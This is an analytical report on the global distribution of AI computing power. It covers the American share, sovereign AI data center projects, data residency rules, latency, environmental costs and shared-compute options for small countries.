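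Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or as much as that many Nvidia H100 chips would provide. If all countries outside the leading two have 18% of that, they share the equivalent of about 3 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These five American companies therefore largely decide where it goes.

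Many governments are trying to change where AI data centers are built. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, tracks 185 government-backed AI projects tied to national interests. Governments announced more infrastructure projects, such as data centers and supercomputers, in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed funding, and the UAE and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds.

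These projects have not visibly reduced the American share, but it is too early to call them a failure because few data centers approved in early 2026 will be running before 2028. The American share was already almost three-quarters in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

### Compute North and Compute South

The best-known map of AI computing is *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), a University of Oxford study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. They listed the cloud regions of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023 and checked which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. A cloud region is a cluster of data centers that customers can choose by location. The list included 187 regions in 39 countries.

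| Group | Who is in it | Best chips in its public clouds, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 15 countries besides the United States and China, all of them rich except India | A100 or H100, suited to training |
| Compute South | 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | V100, an older chip better suited to inference |
| Compute Desert | Every other country | None |

A country can move between these groups quickly. The UAE had three cloud regions in 2023 but no GPUs in any of them, so it belonged to the Compute Desert. By 2026, Abu Dhabi had one of the largest AI sites outside the United States.

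The census also counted regions instead of chips, so a region with a few hundred GPUs counted the same as one with tens of thousands. By that measure China was ahead of the United States, with 27 GPU regions to 22, although it had far fewer advanced chips. The OECD has since automated the method but still can't count chips, because cloud providers don't publish the numbers. The census left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips.

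In 2025 the Oxford team repeated the census with three European providers added. It found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The first census found 101 regions, but the increase doesn't reliably measure growth because the two counts covered different providers and perhaps different chips. In South America, the second census found AI chips only in Brazil, although the first had found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru.

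The Decoder reported that American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 of the regions were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 regions elsewhere, or 58%. That figure overstates their share of the whole market, because the census leaves out small local providers.

### The 775 projects again

Richardson and colleagues reached a similar figure using a different method, in a study first released in August 2025. In 2024 they used the AI search tool Perplexity to look for sovereign computing projects in each of 193 countries, and checked the underlying articles and announcements by hand. If the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and trade databases.

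They recorded each project's host country separately from the nationality of its operator. A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or supplied its cloud service, but not if it only lent money or sold hardware. A data center in Saudi Arabia that used Nvidia chips would therefore count as Saudi-operated if a Saudi company ran it, and as American-operated if Oracle did. By this definition, American companies operated 48% of the projects by value.

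Excluding projects without an identified operator raises the American share of value to about 75%. The paper also attributes about 53% of the value to foreign operators, but this includes Chinese companies' data centers in China. Counting those as domestic lowers the foreign share to about 49% and raises the domestic share from 11% to about 15%.

The paper estimates that US law could reach 76% of the world's computing capacity. That total combines the 54% located in the United States with the 48% of the rest that American companies operate. Replacing the 54% with Epoch's newer figure of 72%, which is for AI chips, raises the total to about 85%, or about 81% if American companies operate none of the 10% in China.

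These figures measure control and are weak evidence of why anyone built a data center in a particular country. The dataset came from a search for sovereign projects, so it was bound to include many with political motives and was less likely to include ordinary commercial data centers. The data cannot show how much would have been built without those motives.

The study found reports of a serious setback, such as a delay, a cancellation or trouble finding customers, for about 12% of the projects. The usual causes were political or regulatory problems in the host country, or shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. Russia had the highest rate, at 36%, followed by Malaysia and Pakistan at 30%. The rate in the Netherlands was 25%, and environmental rules were a recurring obstacle there. Some of these differences may come from press coverage, since a delay that no newspaper reports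 doesn't appear in the data.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

| Change to the American data center | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| It opens a year late | $543 million |
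| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| It loses typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| It opens three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| It needs the extra cooling of a hot climate | $60 million |

At full capacity, the data center would take in nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay costs much less than twelve times that, because most of the revenue is postponed rather than lost, but the delay is still the largest item in the table.

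Cheap land and labor matter less than governments often assume. Chips and other computer equipment make up 70 to 80% of the construction budget and cost about the same everywhere, so a country can offer savings only on the rest. In the model, India's low building costs do not make up for its slower projects, and it ranks fifth. If it built a year faster, it would rise to second.

The report estimates that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The longest wait is usually for a grid connection. Some developers install their own gas turbines as a stopgap, and the estimates average these projects with those that wait for the grid. The estimates exclude planning and permitting before approval, so they probably understate the delay in countries where permits are the main obstacle.

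The ranking is fragile in other ways. The UAE comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, but a prolonged war with Iran would push it down to sixth. The paper, which favors faster building in democracies, calls its conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data secret. But delay would still matter more than land prices or climate unless its effect were much smaller than the paper estimates.

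### How much could a residency rule add?

The Carnegie report names data localization among the things that can raise demand in a country, but it doesn't estimate the effect. In its figures, a 5% increase in revenue raises a data center's value by about 8.5%, while an 18-month delay, which is Germany's disadvantage against the United States, lowers it by about 9%. As a rough guess, a residency rule that raised revenue by a little over 5% could therefore make up for Germany's slow grid.

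AI companies charge about 10% more for regional processing. But customers who don't need local processing will not pay the surcharge, and the AI company may keep it instead of passing it on to the data center's owner.

A data center also needs enough customers. The model assumes customers use 70% of the capacity. If they used only 63% of a data center restricted to local work, it would lose a tenth of its revenue, which would cancel out the surcharge. A country with many banks and hospitals that cannot send their data elsewhere could fill a large data center, but a small country probably could not. This may be why residency rules led Apple and Tesla to build data centers in China, while a similar rule in Russia attracted no major American cloud region.

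Demand for national control is a real source of money for AI computing, but a modest part of total spending. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026 alone. Governments in the Global South announced a little over $200 billion of commitments to sovereign AI between 2024 and 2026, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026). Those commitments include projects such as Stargate UAE, which is intended largely for foreign users.

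### Chips and existing clusters

A country with power, land and permits still needs chips. In the 775-project study, every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs. The first Oxford census found H100 chips in eight cloud regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands. It found none in China's cloud regions, because the United States had banned the chips' export to China.

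China can build large data centers with its own chips, but they have much less computing capacity. Epoch estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's localization rules created plenty of demand for domestic AI computing but could not supply the accelerators. Accelerator supply also limits construction in the Gulf, where the pace depends on American export licenses.

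Friendly countries also had older chips in 2023, which export controls do not explain. Ten experts interviewed by the Oxford team offered other reasons. The first companies to train large models were American, so cloud providers put their best machines near them, and developers elsewhere sent their training work to the United States. One interviewee said there was "no point spreading the capacity everywhere" because so few customers do groundbreaking work. An early lead can last a long time this way, even if its original cause disappears.

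### Estimates of the effect of localization

Economists have tried to measure the cost of data localization, though mostly before the AI boom. Three studies show the main methods:

- **A simulated economy.** In 2014 Bauer and colleagues at ECIPE estimated how data rules reduce productivity and put the result into a model of world trade. Rules that governments had passed or proposed would lower GDP by 0.1% in India, 1.1% in China and 1.7% in Vietnam. Total investment would fall by 1.4%, 1.8% and 3.1%.
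- **A comparison of prices.** In 2015 the Leviathan Security Group compared cloud prices across countries. It found that customers confined to local providers would often pay 30 to 60% more.
- **A statistical comparison of countries.** In 2021 Cory and Dascoli, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, scored how strictly countries restrict data. An increase of one point went with a 7% fall in trade output over five years, a 2.9% fall in productivity and a 1.5% rise in prices in industries that rely on data.

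None of these sources looks at AI data centers separately. The ECIPE estimate covers whole packages of data rules, including ordinary privacy duties, and its result depends on the assumed loss of productivity. The 2021 study built its score from data on market regulation in general, so some of the effects it attributes to data rules may come from other laws. The price comparison is the easiest to interpret, but it is out of date. The hyperscalers have since opened regions in many more countries, and customers of AI services now pay a surcharge much closer to 10%.

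The ECIPE figures also show that a rule can increase data center construction while hurting the economy. If an Indian bank must rent more expensive machines in Mumbai, somebody builds a data center there, but the bank has less to spend on everything else, a loss that a count of new data centers would leave out.

To measure how a new rule affects the construction of AI data centers, a study would ideally compare construction before and after the rule with construction in a similar country without one. But other policies usually change at around the same time. India tightened its telecom rules in the same year that it introduced a tax holiday for foreign cloud companies, so any increase in construction could be due to either.

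### How much does distance matter?

AI companies often advertise local data centers as faster. At the speed of light in fiber, the 13,000 kilometers between Mumbai and Virginia add at least 130 milliseconds to a round trip.

Real networks are somewhat slower, because cables do not run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. *Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms* (2025), a paper on a cryptocurrency network, gives measured delays between Google's cloud regions on different continents. The averages, presumably for the round trip, range from 143 milliseconds for North America to 210 for South America.

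Whether 130 milliseconds matters depends on the task. The computing times in this table are illustrative.

| Task | Computing time | Added by distance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long written answer | 10 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 1.3% |
| 40 steps by an AI agent, each needing a reply from an office computer | 120 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 4.3% |
| The start of a spoken reply | 0.5 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 26% |

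The model streams a long answer, so the user waits for the signal to travel only once rather than for every word, and hardly anyone would notice the added delay from a distant data center. A slightly longer pause is noticeable in a spoken conversation, and the Oxford interviewees gave voice assistants as their example of a service that should run near its users.

Engineers who spread inference across several sites accept some delay too. *SageServe* (2025), a study based on Microsoft's systems, sends requests among American regions about 50 milliseconds apart. It assumes all the regions are in the United States "to avoid issues of data sovereignty". In 50 milliseconds, a signal can travel 5,000 kilometers and back, far enough to cross several borders in Europe. For most text requests, the law limits where the computers can be more than delay does.

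Latency gives providers a reason to build data centers on every continent, but not in every country. A company that wants fast service needs a data center nearby, but it can be in another country. Johor, in Malaysia, can serve Singapore with almost no delay, and most of Europe is within 3,000 kilometers of Frankfurt.

### Why residency affects inference more than training

Protected data, such as medical letters and payment records, normally reaches a model at inference, whereas a developer can usually copy training data once to wherever the model will be trained.

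*Compute North vs. Compute South* reports that developers could usually train in the United States without significant loss of performance. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* rates training as the least portable kind of AI work and inference as easier to move. The two papers use portability in different senses. A developer can choose almost any site with enough power before a training run starts, but cannot easily split the run among distant sites.

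The same paper rates batch analysis, which nobody is waiting for, as the most portable kind of work. Residency rules can reverse that order. The Mumbai bank's overnight analysis of old payments could technically run anywhere in the world, but the Reserve Bank's order requires the records to stay in India. A chat about a recipe is more sensitive to delay, yet no residency rule prevents it from being processed in Virginia.

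Residency rules also affect training if the training data cannot leave. Tesla could not take its Chinese driving video to the United States, and the Mumbai bank could not send a year of payments abroad to train a fraud model. One of the Oxford interviewees said public bodies and large companies in Europe already needed to train models as advanced as GPT-4 on data that had to stay in Europe. The interviewee expected the hyperscalers to respond.

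The census gives this some support. In France, Britain and Japan, customers could rent the A100 in as many regions as the older V100, whereas most other countries had fewer A100 regions or none. But all three also have many AI developers, who would want good chips even without a residency rule.

Most organizations with restricted data will not train a large model from scratch. They can fine-tune an existing open-weight model on their own records. Syed and colleagues give an example that uses eight GPUs for a week, and a hospital or bank could rent that many in most countries with any AI computing. A rule that keeps training data in the country may therefore create many small training jobs without attracting a data center on the scale of those in Abilene or Abu Dhabi.

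### The environmental cost of computing at home

Running AI domestically can also mean using a dirtier electricity grid or a drier location. In their July 2026 study, Syed and colleagues modeled the same cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in several locations. The computers draw about 1.3 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment raise the total to 2.35 megawatts. They estimated emissions by multiplying the electricity used by each grid's average emissions per unit of electricity, and they also estimated the water needed for evaporative cooling.

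| Location | Water per year, in million liters | CO₂ per year, in tons |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |
| Oregon | Not estimated | 1,647 |
| Sweden | Not estimated | 412 |

Bangladesh's grid runs almost entirely on fossil fuels, while Kenya's is 90% clean, largely because of geothermal power and hydropower. The same computing therefore produces about seven times as many emissions in Bangladesh as in Kenya, and 35 times as many as in Sweden. The gap with Sweden may be larger in practice, because the study assumes an inefficient building in every location and a hyperscaler in Sweden would probably run an efficient one.

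The paper's figure for the UAE, 34.3 million liters of water a year, would supply 940 people for the whole year at 100 liters a day each, though the paper compares it with their daily needs. People in the UAE use more than 500 liters a day, so it would supply fewer than 190 of them. One such cluster doesn't threaten the country's water supply. But Stargate UAE's first phase draws roughly a hundred times as much power, so with the same cooling it could use more than 3 billion liters a year.

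In the model, immersion cooling, which submerges the computers in liquid, would cut the UAE cluster's water use by 98%. It would do little to reduce emissions, which depend more on the power grid than on cooling.

These estimates are for hypothetical clusters and use national averages, so they are better for comparing countries than for choosing a site. Wind and solar power, for example, bring coastal India's emissions well below the national figure. Syed and colleagues also conclude that no country can maximize AI sovereignty, protect the environment and keep water and power affordable for its citizens all at once. They show that these goals conflict in the four places they studied, but a rich country with plenty of hydropower might come close to achieving all three.

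Providers can reduce emissions by moving flexible work to cleaner grids. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) cites evidence that latency, spare capacity and regulation limit these reductions. A residency rule adds to these limits, since it forbids a company in Dhaka from sending its work to Sweden even if the work isn't urgent.

Governments that require data to stay in the country can overlook where the data centers should go. Bangladesh's draft AI policy would impose this requirement on health, biometric, financial and security data, and it calls for central purchasing of GPUs. According to Syed and colleagues, it does not say where to put the data centers, though more than a fifth of the country floods in an average year and the power supply is unreliable. A flood could cut off a hospital's AI service even if the hospital had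 met the residency rule.

### What small countries can do instead

Small countries can share a data center. Suppose ten countries each need an average of 16 machines. Under the rough rule used to size spare capacity for national pools, each needs eight spares, or 80 in all, but a single shared pool needs only about 25. They could also put the data center in whichever country has the cleanest power and the least risk of flooding.

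Europe already does this for research. LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, has almost 12,000 GPUs and belongs to a joint program of European governments. A smaller African project at the University of Cape Town has about $4.2 million for a shared computing center. According to CNAS, it aims to have 100 users in its first year and 300 at five or more institutions by its third. The center could help researchers a good deal, but it is far too small to run a national health service's AI.

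Countries can share a data center only if each country's law accepts data held in the host country. The EU's proposed rules would allow this within the Union, because they let data be held in any member state. Kenya could host AI for its neighbors' hospitals only if those neighbors did not require the records to stay at home. The countries sharing a data center would also have to agree on who gets to use the computers during a shortage and whether the host's police may search them. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg offers a model for handling police searches. A second site in another participating country would protect the group against a war or a change of government in the first host country.

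Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries that cannot afford a full AI industry should still pool some computing capacity. The pool would make their dependence on foreign suppliers reversible, since a government with no fallback has little leverage if a supplier ignores its rules. On this view, the pool can be much smaller than normal demand requires, as long as it can run the most important services in an emergency.

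Brookings (2026) recommends a broader approach called "managed interdependence". A government would list what it depends on at each level, from electricity and chips to models, and then reduce the dependencies it can afford to change. It could buy from several suppliers and require in its contracts that it can move its data and software between them. This costs much less than a national data center, but it requires officials who understand the systems well enough to test switching suppliers before they have to do it. Small countries often have few such officials.

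Small models are another option, which Syed and colleagues prefer for poor countries. They note that a model with 400 million parameters can run on a smartphone for less than 9 kilowatt-hours a year. A clinic with such a model can keep its records on the device and keep working during a power cut. The model will make more mistakes than a large one, so it is better suited to a narrow task, such as sorting messages from patients, than to a difficult diagnosis. The clinic could send harder cases to a shared or foreign model, if the law allows this once patients' names are removed.
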